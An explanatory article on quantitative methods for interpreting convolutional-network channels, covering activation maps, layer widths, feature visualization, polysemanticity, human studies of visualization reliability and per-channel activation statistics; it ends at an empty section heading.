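# Quantitative methods for interpreting convolutional layers with many channels

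## What is a channel, and what data does a layer of channels produce?

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mainly for images, that consists of a stack of layers. The first layer takes in pixel values, each later layer takes in the numbers the previous layer produced, and the last layer produces a score for each category the network can assign, such as "Labrador retriever" or "sports car". Engineers choose the number and size of the layers. A training procedure sets the weights, the millions of numbers that determine what each layer computes, by adjusting them on labelled images until the scores are mostly right. Training produces a network that classifies well, but no explanation of how it does so. Interpretability researchers try to provide one by working out what the middle layers compute.

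Much of this work on convolutional layers concerns channels. A channel is one feature detector, which the layer applies at every position of the image. One channel may respond to vertical edges, another to dog snouts. Layers commonly have several hundred channels and sometimes two thousand, too many for anyone to judge reliably by eye, so researchers use averaging, correlation, clustering and compression. These methods need a table of numbers, but the arithmetic of convolution gives a layer's output a different form.

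### From a filter to an activation map

A grey image is a single grid of brightness values. A convolutional layer places a 3×3 grid of weights over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel under it, and adds the nine products to get one number. It then slides the weights along by one pixel and repeats the calculation until every position has a number. These numbers form a new grid.

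Suppose each row of the weights is −1, 0, 1. The weighted sum is 3 for a patch whose right column is bright (1) and whose other columns are dark (0). It is 0 for an evenly lit patch and −3 for a patch where only the left column is bright. The layer then adds a constant, called the bias, and replaces any negative result with zero, an operation called the rectified linear unit (ReLU). With a bias of −1, the outputs for the three patches are 2, 0 and 0. These weights crudely detect edges that go from dark on the left to bright on the right.

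A colour image already has three grids (red, green and blue), and a deep layer receives one grid from every channel of the layer before. The weights that compute one output channel are therefore a stack of small grids, one for each input channel. The whole stack is a filter, and each small grid in it is a kernel slice. For a 3×3 filter *k* over *C* input channels, the output at row *i* and column *j* is

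$$y_k(i,j)=\max\Big(0,\; b_k+\sum_{c=1}^{C}\;\sum_{u=-1}^{1}\;\sum_{v=-1}^{1} w_{k,c}(u,v)\,x_c(i+u,\,j+v)\Big)$$

Here $x_c$ is the grid from input channel *c*, $w_{k,c}$ is the kernel slice connecting input channel *c* to output channel *k*, and $b_k$ is the bias. The triple sum is a dot product between the filter and one block of the input. The Stanford course notes *CS231n Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Recognition* describe every neuron as such a dot product, optionally followed by a non-linearity.

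The weights in the formula do not depend on the position (*i*, *j*), so a filter that responds to snouts at the top left of an image also responds to them at the bottom right. Each filter produces one channel, and each channel produces one grid of values per image, called its activation map. Many papers call a channel a "unit" or a "neuron", while others use "neuron" only for one channel at one position.

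### How many numbers a layer holds

*Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the VGG networks, whose simple design makes the counting easy. Their input is an image of 224×224 pixels. Four pooling steps, each of which keeps the largest value in every 2×2 window, shrink the grid from 224 positions on a side to 112, 56, 28 and then 14. The convolutions don't change the grid size, because the network pads each side of their input with one row or column of zeros. In the last block of the 16-layer version, each layer takes 512 channels as input and produces 512 channels, using 3×3 filters.

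Every output channel needs a kernel slice for every input channel, so a layer with 512 input and 512 output channels has 512 × 512 = 262,144 slices. Each slice holds nine weights, so the layer has 2,359,296 weights, plus 512 biases. A person who looked at each slice for one second would need about 73 hours. Simonyan and Zisserman's formula comes to 9*C*² weights per layer with *C* input and *C* output channels, so doubling *C* quadruples the number of both weights and slices.

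A 14×14 grid has 196 positions, so a layer with 512 channels produces 196 × 512 = 100,352 activations for a single image. The layer computes new activations for every image, while its weights stay fixed after training.

Three other networks recur in this literature. AlexNet won the ImageNet image-recognition competition in 2012. *Going deeper with convolutions* (Szegedy, Liu and colleagues, 2014) introduced InceptionV1, also known as GoogLeNet. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNet-50. Their widths, or numbers of channels per layer, are as follows.

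| Network | Layer | Channels | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | convolution 1 | 96 | 55×55 |
| | convolution 2 | 256 | 27×27 |
| | convolutions 3 and 4 | 384 each | 13×13 |
| | convolution 5 | 256 | 13×13 |
| InceptionV1 | first two full-width convolutions | 64, 192 | 112×112, 56×56 |
| | mixed3a, 3b | 256, 480 | 28×28 |
| | mixed4a, 4b, 4c | 512 each | 14×14 |
| | mixed4d, 4e | 528, 832 | 14×14 |
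| | mixed5a, 5b | 832, 1,024 | 7×7 |
| ResNet-50 | first convolution | 64 | 112×112 |
| | block outputs, four stages | 256, 512, 1,024, 2,048 | 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 |
| | 3×3 layers inside the blocks | 64, 128, 256, 512 | 56×56, 28×28, 14×14, 7×7 |

The number of channels grows with depth while the spatial grid shrinks. The final block output of ResNet-50 has four times as many channels as the VGG layer above but a quarter as many positions (49), so both produce 100,352 activations per image.

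"Layer" also means something slightly different in each row of the table, which matters when comparing results. AlexNet was split between two graphics processors, so a filter in its second layer spans only 48 of the 96 input channels. An InceptionV1 "layer" is a block of parallel branches whose output channels are concatenated; the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the first block's width as 64 + 128 + 32 + 32 = 256. The larger filters in those branches take their input from a narrow 1×1 convolution instead of the whole preceding layer. A ResNet-50 block adds its input, or a linear projection of it, to the output of its last filters, channel by channel, before the final ReLU. Each channel at the end of the block therefore carries a running sum that no single filter produces.

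### Turning activations into a matrix

Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues (2018), in *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, represent a layer's response to one image as a three-dimensional block of numbers. Two axes give the position in the image, and the third gives the channel. A set of images produces one block per image, but most statistical methods take a matrix with one row per observation and one column per variable. The channels become the columns because they are what the analyst wants to compare, but the analyst has to choose what counts as an observation.

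One option is to give each image one row. The analyst reduces each activation map to a single number, usually its mean or maximum, so 10,000 images give a matrix of 10,000 rows and 512 columns, one per channel. The matrix takes up only about 20 megabytes at four bytes per value, and it suits questions about whole images, such as which channels respond to pictures of beaches.

Summarizing a channel by its mean or maximum discards the location of its responses. A mean of 0.1 can come from a channel that takes the value 0.1 at all 196 positions, or from one that takes 19.6 at one position and zero elsewhere. The maximum distinguishes these two cases, but it doesn't show how many positions responded, and a single stray response can set it. Neither number shows whether two channels responded in the same place. A wheel detector and a window detector can give the same values for one car as for a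 bicycle on the left of the picture and a house on the right.

The other option is to use one row per position. Each row holds the 512 values that the layer computed at one place in one image, so the same 10,000 images give 1.96 million rows, or about four gigabytes. The table preserves which values occur together at a position but not how the positions are arranged, so shuffling the rows does not change the correlations between columns. On a 14×14 grid, 52 of the 196 positions lie on the border, where part of the 3×3 window covers padding instead of image, so over a quarter of the rows come from a slightly different calculation.

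Giving each image one row of 100,352 columns keeps every value, but it records a snout at the top left and a snout at the bottom right in different columns. This loses the main convenience of convolution, which is that a channel detects the same pattern at any position.

The 1.96 million position rows are also not independent samples, because neighbouring windows overlap. In a 3×3 layer, two adjacent outputs share six of their nine input positions. The overlap is even greater in pixels. In the first layer of the last block of the 16-layer VGG, each activation depends on a region 132 pixels wide, and the region shifts by only 16 pixels from one position to the next. Natural images are also smooth, so neighbouring patches tend to have similar content. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) justifies a design that needs less computation partly by the expectation that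 nearby activations are highly correlated.

If a channel's values at any two positions of the same image have correlation ρ, a standard formula from survey statistics says that *m* positions are equivalent to *m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones for estimating the channel's average. With 196 positions and an illustrative ρ of 0.1, each image provides the equivalent of about 9.6 independent samples, and the 1.96 million rows about 96,000. A significance test that treats every row as independent will greatly overstate significance. Splitting the rows at random also fails to produce independent halves, since almost every row in the held-out half has neighbours from its own image in the other half. Splitting and resampling by whole images avoids both problems, as does drawing one random position from each image, though that discards data.

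### Weights, activations and effects

Besides the activation matrix, a researcher can examine a channel's weights or measure the channel's effect on the network's output. These three approaches can lead to different conclusions about the same channel.

Weights can be examined without running any images through the network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined the 5×5 kernel slice that joins an early curve detector in InceptionV1 to a later, more selective one with the same orientation. They found positive weights along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around it, and read this as a rule for responding where short pieces of curve line up into a longer one. Even in this clean case, the slice they displayed is an approximation, because it is the product of two successive convolutions, a narrow 1×1 and a 5×5, with the ReLU between them left out.

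Activations depend on the images as much as on the network. A channel for snakes will look dead on a collection of kitchen photographs.

Researchers can measure a channel's effect on the output by ablation or estimate it by attribution. In an ablation, the researcher removes the channel's output or fixes it at a constant, then records how the network's scores change. Attribution requires no intervention. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* uses a simple version, which multiplies the channel's activation by the rate at which the output rises with that activation. The two methods can disagree. Suppose an output equals max(0, *a* + *b* − 5) and channels *a* and *b* are both at 4. The output is 3 and rises one for one with *a*, so attribution credits *a* with 4, but setting *a* to zero lowers the output by only 3. Attribution also credits *b* with 4, for a total of 8, more than the whole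 output. A channel can also respond strongly to every dog in the dataset and have almost no effect on the output, if the next layer's weights on it are near zero.

### Describing what a channel responds to

Two kinds of picture serve as the usual description of a channel. Feature visualization is an image that an optimiser synthesises to activate the channel strongly. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* writes it as a search for the image that maximises the channel's total activation over all positions:

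$$\text{img}^*=\arg\max_{\text{img}}\sum_{x,y}h_{n,x,y,z}(\text{img})$$

where *h* is the activation, *n* the layer, *z* the channel, and *x* and *y* the position. The weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The optimiser usually starts from random noise and nudges the pixels step by step, while jitter, small rotations and penalties on fine-grained noise keep the result legible. For channel 484 in layer mixed4d of InceptionV1 the procedure yields wheels. Driving the same channel as far negative as possible, before the ReLU, yields something that seems to have eyes, which nobody would have guessed from the wheels.

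To find a channel's top-activating images, the analyst runs a dataset of real photographs through the network and keeps those on which the channel responds most strongly. For the curve detectors in InceptionV1's layer mixed3b, Olah and colleagues found that the strongest ImageNet images reliably contained curves in the expected orientation, and that moderate responses came from less perfect curves. But things occur together in photographs. If the top images all show a dog with a tennis ball, the analyst can't tell from them whether the channel responds to the dog, the ball or both. A synthesised image helps because everything in it raised the activation, or at least was allowed by the optimiser's constraints.

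Some channels are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The standard example is channel 55 of InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Its feature visualizations contain whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets, with no shared shape that might explain all of them. A channel that responds to dog heads from every angle is not polysemantic, because all its images show the same subject. Polysemantic channels make weights hard to interpret, because if a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one kernel slice represents 25 possible connections.

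The superposition hypothesis is that such channels exist because a layer represents more features than it has channels, by giving features overlapping combinations of channels. *Zoom In* presents a circuit in InceptionV1 as evidence. Layer mixed4c has a channel that responds to cars, with wheels below and windows above. The next layer has no pure car channel, and the car signal is spread over several channels that mostly respond to dogs.

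In a toy example of how this could work, one channel responds to terriers, another responds to poodles, and a car raises both to 1. A later filter that adds the two and subtracts 1 gives 0 for either dog alone and 1 for a car, so the two channels carry three features. The filter also gives 1 when a terrier and a poodle appear at the same position, so the scheme is useful only if the features seldom occur together. It suits wide layers because a space of *n* dimensions has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. But one circuit in one network is weak evidence for a general account of layers, and Olah and colleagues call the wider claims of their essay speculative.

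In the toy case, "car" corresponds to a direction, not to either channel alone. A direction is a weighted combination of channels, and its value at each position is the weighted sum of the channels' values there. A single channel is the simplest direction, with weight 1 on itself and 0 on the rest. In the activation matrix, a direction is a new column formed as a weighted sum of the existing ones, and factorisation methods search for such columns that might describe the layer better. Channels differ from other directions because ReLU acts on each channel separately, so replacing the channels with arbitrary mixtures before ReLU would change what the network computes.

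## Why does looking at filters become unreliable as channels multiply?

Looking at filters works well only in the first layer of a network. Each filter there has three kernel slices, one each for red, green and blue, so we can display it as a small colour picture. AlexNet's first layer has 96 such filters of 11×11 pixels, which all fit on one page. The pictures are also easy to interpret. Among patches with equal norm, the one whose values are proportional to the filter's weights gives the largest dot product, so the picture of a first-layer filter shows the patch that activates it most.

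Looking at filters becomes unreliable in deeper layers for several separate reasons. The filters can no longer be viewed as images, a viewer has time to inspect only some of the channels, people remember and publish the striking ones, and even a good picture of a single channel can mislead. Adding channels makes some of these problems worse but has little effect on others.

### Deep filters have no natural picture

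A filter in the last block of the 16-layer VGG network has 512 slices of 3×3 weights. A screen has three colours, so a single colour image can show only three slices, and there are over 22 million ways to choose them. The bigger difficulty is interpreting the weights, because the input channels aren't colours. For example, a large positive weight on input channel 217 means that the filter responds more when that channel is active, but a reader can't relate this to images without knowing what channel 217 detects.

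*Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) treats this lack of context as one of three barriers to reading deep weights, along with indirect interactions and scale. The article, part of the same InceptionV1 project as *Zoom In*, supplies the missing context by putting a feature visualization beside each input and output channel. It compares these pictures to the variable names a programmer assigns when reverse-engineering a compiled program. This helps, but the reading of a weight then depends on the label being right, and a label such as "snout" can hide the other meanings of a polysemantic channel.

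Indirect interactions arise because researchers often want to relate channels that aren't in adjacent layers. Voss and colleagues relate them through "expanded weights", products of successive layers' weights like the one behind the curve-detector slice in *Zoom In*. These products leave out the ReLU, which can make them badly misleading. Let *d* be the amount of fine texture on the left of a patch minus the amount on the right. One channel computes max(0, *d*), another computes max(0, −*d*), and a boundary detector adds the two. The boundary detector gives 3 both when *d* = 3 and when *d* = −3. Without the ReLUs, the sum is *d* − *d* = 0 for every image, so the expanded weight is zero even though the detector responds to *d*. The same cancellation occurs in practice for channel 345 of layer mixed3b, which texture detectors two layers back both excite and inhibit, depending on the context.

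Scale is the barrier that depends most directly on the number of channels. Voss and colleagues generally looked at a channel's largest weights and left out the long tail of small ones. They consider how much this omission hides and answer "We don't know", adding that polysemantic channels suggest the small weights could be important.

Looking at a filter's largest weights becomes unreliable as channels multiply because many small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. Suppose a filter has ten weights of 0.5 and 502 weights of 0.02, and every input channel has the value 1. The ten large weights contribute 5. The small ones contribute about 10 if they are all positive, but if their signs are random they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about plus or minus 0.45. The ten largest weights could therefore account for nearly all of the filter's output or only a third of it.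 Finding out which requires computing the sum over real activations, not just inspecting the weights.

To display a deep filter as a picture, Voss and colleagues compress its input channels to three components with NMF (non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table by adding up a few non-negative parts) and show the components as red, green and blue. In layer mixed5b of InceptionV1, this quickly reveals weights arranged in horizontal bands. The picture shows where in the window the weights lie, so a researcher can use it to check that training has produced some spatial structure, but it doesn't show what the three colours stand for.

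### How many channels must a viewer see?

Suppose a researcher gives up on weights and looks at one feature visualization, or one page of top-activating images, for each channel. Nobody has unlimited patience, so they look at a random sample. If a layer has *N* channels, *m* of which form a family that does similar work, a sample of *n* channels misses the whole family with probability

$$P(\text{miss})=\prod_{i=0}^{m-1}\frac{N-n-i}{N-i}$$

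Each factor is the chance that one more member of the family falls outside the sample, given that the earlier ones did. For 20 channels out of 512 and a family of ten, the factors run from 492/512 down to 483/503. Their product is 0.67, so the viewer sees none of the family about two times in three. For a family of six, the number of high-low frequency detectors that Voss and colleagues factorised together, the chance of seeing none is 79%.

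Noticing a family also requires seeing at least two of its members, and a sample of 20 contains two or more of the ten only about 5% of the time. The table gives the sample sizes needed for a 95% chance, along with the number of pairs of channels in the layer.

| Channels in the layer | Sample needed to see one of a family of ten | Sample needed to see two | Pairs of channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 16 | 24 | 2,016 |
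| 512 | 132 | 201 | 130,816 |
| 2,048 | about 530 | about 806 | 2,096,128 |

To find one member of a family of fixed size, the viewer has to look at roughly a quarter of the layer, whatever its width. The share is smaller if families grow with the layer. If a layer of 2,048 channels had 40 members where the layer of 512 had ten, a sample of about 146 channels would be enough. Wider layers therefore mainly make small families harder to find, while common ones remain easy to find.

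Looking at every channel solves the sampling problem, but comparing the channels is still difficult. At 30 seconds per channel, 512 channels take a little over four hours and 2,048 take 17. To find channels that resemble each other, the viewer may have to notice that a picture matches one seen hours earlier, and doubling the number of channels roughly quadruples the number of pairs to compare. Some matches will also be coincidences. If one unrelated pair in a thousand happened to look alike, a layer of 512 channels would produce about 130 false matches. Statisticians treat this kind of problem with corrections for multiple tests.

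Checking the viewer's impressions takes even longer. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel measured how well people understand individual channels by having about 30 people answer questions on each one. They estimated that covering the roughly 7,000 channels of InceptionV1 this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost around 25,000 US dollars. At that rate, one layer of 512 channels would cost about 1,800 dollars.

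### Which channels end up in the figures?

The channels shown in papers aren't a random sample. A researcher who has looked through a layer remembers the channel for dog snouts and forgets the forty that had no recognisable pattern. A figure also has room for perhaps ten examples, which is 16% of a layer with 64 channels but 0.5% of a layer with 2,048.

The clearest channel also tends to be clearer in a wider layer. If the clarity of channels followed a normal distribution, the clearest of 100 channels would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the clearest of 1,000 would be 3.2 above. The figures in a paper could therefore become more impressive as networks grow wider, even if the typical channel did not change.

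In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether hand-picking channels matters in practice. They compared InceptionV1 channels chosen as particularly interpretable, mostly by the inventors of the visualization method, with channels drawn at random. People predicted the responses of the hand-picked channels slightly better, but the difference was not significant with synthesised images (p = 0.18) or photographs (p = 0.59). Borowski and colleagues conclude that hand-picking is a minor issue.

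This result is only partly reassuring, because the experiment was small, all the hand-picked channels came from one branch of the Inception blocks, and the task was so easy that most channels did well, which left little room for a difference to appear. The experiment also tested only whether showcase channels are easier to understand than ordinary ones. A set of examples can be as easy to understand as ordinary channels and still misrepresent the layer, for instance by including five animal detectors and none of the layer's more numerous texture detectors.

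The later human studies sampled channels at random to avoid selection bias. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel first drew a layer at random and then a channel within it, because drawing from all channels at once would have favoured the late layers, which contain most of the channels.

### Can people use the pictures to predict a channel?

The remaining problem is that a viewer can form a clear but wrong idea of what a channel detects from a clear picture, even in a layer with one channel. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026), a recent paper on explaining neurons in words, notes that people still typically need to inspect visualizations manually to judge whether they are reasonable. But a person's sense that a picture is reasonable is a poor guide, so several groups have measured whether the pictures let people predict anything.

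In the study by Borowski and colleagues, participants saw nine images that activate an InceptionV1 channel strongly and nine that activate it weakly. They then had to choose which of two new photographs activates the channel more. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With synthesised feature visualizations as the examples, the ten participants of the first experiment were right 82% of the time. With ordinary ImageNet photographs instead, they were right 92% of the time, and their correct answers came nearly four seconds faster. Without example images, their accuracy was close to chance.

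The result surprised the researchers, who had included the photographs as a simple baseline. In a second experiment with 23 participants, the gap was even larger, with 91% accuracy for photographs and 72% for synthesised images. When participants saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 73% for photographs and about 65% for synthesised images. Experts did no better than lay people.

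Borowski and colleagues designed the task to get the best performance possible. The two test photographs came from opposite extremes of the channel's responses, so a rough idea of the channel was often enough. The example photographs also had an advantage because the test images were photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that the networks process natural images in use, and that an explanation has limited value if it doesn't carry over to those images. This reply is convincing, at least for most purposes.

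In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested a strength that defenders of feature visualization could still claim: that it separates causes from things that merely occur together, like the dog and the tennis ball. They took a photograph that strongly activates an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies, each with a 90×90-pixel square in a different place, filled with the average colour of the area it covered. One square hid the region that mattered most to the channel, and the other hid the region that mattered least. Participants had to choose the copy that still activated the channel strongly.

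Crowdworkers shown synthesised images were right about 67% of the time. Those shown photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except the most important patch scored between 66% and 67%, so isolating the cause gave no measurable advantage. The control group saw no example images and still scored 60%. Some of that accuracy comes from general knowledge about photographs. Always choosing the copy in which the main object stayed visible gave 63%, as did always choosing the copy whose square covered the more uniform area. The examples added only a few percentage points to what a person could score while ignoring the channel.

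The two lead authors took the test themselves and scored 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the crowdworkers, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The squares might explain them, because a square of fixed size can't neatly cover a whisker or an ear, and for some images the two copies activated the channel almost equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference in activation was larger. The study is good evidence that synthesised images have no special advantage in showing what causes a channel to activate, but weaker evidence about how much people can learn from pictures in general.

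Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later returned to the easier choice between two photographs and collected over 130,000 responses on 767 channels (or comparable units in the transformers) from nine networks. People scored about 80% with photographs as examples, and lower with synthesised images in every network where these were tested.

They then made the task slightly harder for ResNet-50 and for a version of it trained on image–text pairs. The test pairs now came from around the 99th percentile of the channel's responses instead of from the very strongest and weakest images. Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply in both networks. With synthesised images, tested only on the ordinary ResNet-50, it fell almost to chance. Responses at the 99th percentile are still unusual, since only one image in a hundred exceeds them. It seems people had learned what the images that produce a channel's strongest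 responses look like, but little about the rest of its behaviour.

The harder test might be unfair if the moderate responses came from a different kind of image than the strongest ones. The measured activations form a single peak that tapers off smoothly, with no separate bump at the top, which rules out one version of this objection. But a polysemantic channel can respond to cats and cars with overlapping strengths, and its activations would then also form a single smooth peak. Even in that case, the practical conclusion would hold, because the top images would be an incomplete description of the channel.

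### What a maximum leaves open

*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect these failures. Even a perfect feature visualization shows only where a function is largest, and we can infer little about a function's other values from its maximum.

Two networks might each have a channel that computes a weighted sum of an ear signal and a whisker signal, each between 0 and 1. The first channel gives ears a weight of 0.9 and whiskers a weight of 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Both channels reach their maximum of 1 when ears and whiskers are fully present and their minimum of 0 when neither is present, so perfect visualizations of the two channels would be identical. Yet for an image with ears and no whiskers, the first channel outputs 0.9 and the second outputs 0.1.

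Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. They consider a user who knows the exact inputs that maximise and minimise a function, and the function's values at both. Without seeing either picture, the user could always guess the midpoint of the two values and never be wrong by more than half the range. The theorem shows that, in the worst case, the pictures allow no better guarantee than guessing the midpoint. For any prediction method and any function, another function of the same class has the same extreme inputs and values but makes the method err by at least half the range for some input. This holds for arbitrary functions, neural networks and even functions that only ever increase. The pictures don't even guarantee a correct answer to whether a new image's value will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The exceptions are narrow, such as constant functions, straight lines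 in one variable and, for the last question only, functions known to change very slowly.

The theorem concerns guarantees. The counterexample function exists in the class, but training may rarely or never produce it. People scored 82% with synthesised images in the first study, so on real networks the extremes do carry some information about other images. The theorem does show that even an optimiser that finds the true maximum every time would not fix the problem.

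Geirhos and colleagues also tested how an ordinary InceptionV1 processes visualizations. They used the final layer, where each output stands for a known class, and synthesized an image for each class. If the image for "airplane" explains how the network recognizes airplanes, it should activate roughly the same channels in earlier layers as photographs of airplanes do. For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations for synthesized images and photographs, then rescaled it so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of two different classes.

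Through about the first two thirds of the layers, the similarity score was close to 0, meaning that a synthesised airplane activated those layers about as differently from a real airplane as a photograph of a pizza would. The similarity rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same pattern.

Part of the gap may be harmless. Photographs of airplanes share blue sky and runways, so a synthesised image without them will reasonably score lower. Geirhos and colleagues accept that early layers could differ, since a visualization may have unusual colours and textures. They object to the gap in the middle layers, which supposedly detect parts of objects and where an image of an airplane should resemble other airplanes. The test covers only the outputs of one network and one visualization method, so it doesn't directly measure how visualizations of middle channels behave.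 Still, it fits the human results well. If synthesised images produce high activations in an unusual way, studying them will poorly prepare people to predict responses to photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations show almost anything without changing how the network processes ordinary images.

Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualization for exploration, but not for confirmation, and they suggest always combining it with other evidence such as dataset images. Whiskers in a visualization are a good reason to suspect that a channel responds to cats. The researcher can then test this by running photographs of cats, foxes and brushes through the network, so that a misleading picture wastes some computation instead of leading to a false conclusion. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* builds a procedure on this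 idea, in which one step proposes a concept for a neuron and a later step constructs inputs for that concept and measures whether the activation changes as expected.

### Do newer visualization methods fix the problem?

Most of the results above concern a visualization method from 2017, and newer methods produce much better-looking images. One of these, MACO, matches the strength of each spatial frequency to that of typical photographs and optimises only how the frequencies line up. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a human test of MACO that closely follows the task with the covered squares, with 174 participants and channels or units from VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Both the kind of visualization and the network significantly predicted how often people chose correctly. However, the comparison included a control group that saw no visualization, so the overall effect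 of visualization type could come partly from seeing any picture at all.

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) adjusts an image until each channel in selected earlier layers has the same distribution of activations as it does for a set of real reference images. It does this instead of maximising the activation. For a channel inside the network, the references are the image patches that activate it most. The method also weights each earlier activation by its relevance to the target channel. Without that weighting, the picture for a channel that detects birds' beaks might include grass, because birds often stand on it.

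The improvement in appearance is large. Görgün and colleagues used CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, to identify the class in visualizations of ResNet-50's outputs. It was right for 67% of the VITAL images, 13% of the MACO images and 7% of those made with the standard 2017 technique, compared with 69% of real photographs. On ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, the older methods fell to 7% and 3%, while VITAL stayed at 64%. The older methods evidently produce images that are hard to recognise when applied to modern networks, whether or not those images are faithful.

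For channels inside the network, the evidence is harder to judge. In one study, 58 participants rated how well visualizations matched crops that strongly activate a channel, and VITAL received far more high ratings than MACO. But VITAL imitates the statistics of strongly activating patches, so it comes close to optimising for this resemblance directly. A second study, in which people chose between options, also favoured VITAL. High ratings show that the images summarise a channel's strongest examples well, but not whether people can predict its moderate responses, which is where the earlier pictures failed. VITAL should also do well on the similarity test of Geirhos and colleagues, but partly because it is designed to match intermediate activations.

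The method takes two to three minutes per inner channel, so a layer of 512 would take 17 to 26 hours of computing. That is feasible, but someone still has to look at the results.

Methods that stay close to photographs share their weaknesses. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that if a researcher collects every image above an activation threshold, most of them may barely exceed it. Suppose the number of images falls off exponentially with activation, and those above the threshold exceed it by 1 unit on average. Then 63% of them lie within 1 unit of the threshold, wherever the researcher sets it. Raising the threshold slightly removes many of the examples, and the channel may then appear to detect something else.

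Zhou and colleagues propose replacing the cutoff with a gradual weighting. Each natural image *x* gets a weight proportional to exp(β*s*(*x*)), where *s* is the activation and β controls how strongly the weighting favours high values. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, then samples from the weighted distribution. In a two-dimensional toy problem, a small change in the target activation altered the resulting distribution 25% to 54% less than it did with a cutoff.

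The argument applies to any score, including the activation of a convolutional channel. But the experiments on a real model used learned features instead of channels, and the model came from DINOv3, a family consisting mainly of vision transformers, so the benefit for convolutional layers remains untested by these experiments. Görgün and colleagues also repeat an older concern that when an image generator supplies part of the picture, it is unclear how much of what the viewer sees comes from the network under study.

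### Does width make a single channel harder to understand?

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel found no practically relevant difference in interpretability between any of nine networks, including ResNet-50 and WideResNet-50, which has twice as many channels in the 3×3 layers inside its blocks. Before the experiment, they had considered the plausible argument that extra width should help because, if the superposition hypothesis is right, a wider layer could give more features a channel of their own. Comparing two networks can't exclude a small effect of width, and automatic scoring of far more channels has since given wider layers somewhat higher average scores. Neither result suggests that the typical channel becomes harder to understand as its layer grows.

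Misleading pictures are therefore a problem at any width. The ear and whisker example needed only one channel with two inputs, and the theorem doesn't depend on the number of other channels in the layer. Coverage and selection, however, get worse with width even if every picture is perfectly accurate, because the viewer sees a smaller share of the layer, compares a smaller share of the pairs and has more striking examples to choose from. A computer can remove those two difficulties by processing every channel in the same way. This doesn't solve the problem of misleading pictures, since a statistic calculated only from a channel's strongest responses would miss the same information as a picture of them.

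## What do simple activation statistics reveal about a channel?

The way to treat every channel alike with the least computation is to run a dataset through the network once and keep a few running totals for each channel. The sums of the activations and of their squares give the mean and variance. Also summing the third and fourth powers gives the kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. It equals 3 for a normal distribution and is high when rare, extreme values account for most of the variance. A counter gives the fraction of zeros, and one stored number gives the maximum. Upper quantiles, such as the value that only 1% of activations exceed, need a histogram or a random sample. For a layer with 512 channels, the result is a table of about 3,000 numbers, regardless of the number of images.

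Suppose channel A takes the value 5 at 2% of positions and 0 elsewhere, while channel B takes the value 0.2 at half of the positions and 0 elsewhere. Both have a mean of 0.1, but A has a variance of 0.49 and a kurtosis of 48, while B has a variance of 0.01 and a kurtosis of 1. These differences may well mean that A detects something specific and B doesn't, but each of these statistics can also be high or low for uninteresting reasons.

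| Statistic | Tempting reading | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High mean | The network relies on the channel | The filter has large weights and the next layer scales them back down |
| Low mean | The channel is unimportant | The channel detects something small or rare |
| High variance | The channel carries a lot of information | Large weights again |
| Low variance | The channel is nearly constant | The dataset lacks the subject that would activate it |
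| Many zeros | The channel is specialised or redundant | A strongly negative bias |
| Few zeros | The channel is unspecific | A positive bias, or a texture found in most images |
| High maximum | The channel has a clear favourite pattern | One odd image; larger datasets also give larger maxima |
| High upper quantiles | The channel responds strongly to a recurring subject | Large weights, or a dataset full of that subject |
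| High kurtosis | The channel is a selective detector | A strict threshold applied to ordinary noise |
| Low kurtosis | The channel doesn't single anything out | Its subject appears in about half of the patches |

A channel can have large weights without having a large effect on the network's output, because ReLU satisfies max(0, *az*) = *a* · max(0, *z*) for any positive number *a*. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by 10 and dividing the next layer's weights on that channel by 10 leaves the output unchanged. The channel's mean, maximum and quantiles would rise tenfold and its variance a hundredfold. The fraction of zeros and the kurtosis would not change, so they are safer for comparing channels.

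Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 and many other networks apply between the convolution and the ReLU, can make these statistics misleading. During training it subtracts the channel's mean, divides by its standard deviation, multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The statistics after the ReLU therefore depend heavily on γ and β. If the normalised values follow a normal distribution and β is 0, half of the outputs are zero and the kurtosis is about 5. If β is −2γ, 98% of the outputs are zero and the kurtosis is about 190. A channel that receives pure noise can thus look much more like a specialised detector than channel A does.

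### Channels that are mostly or always zero

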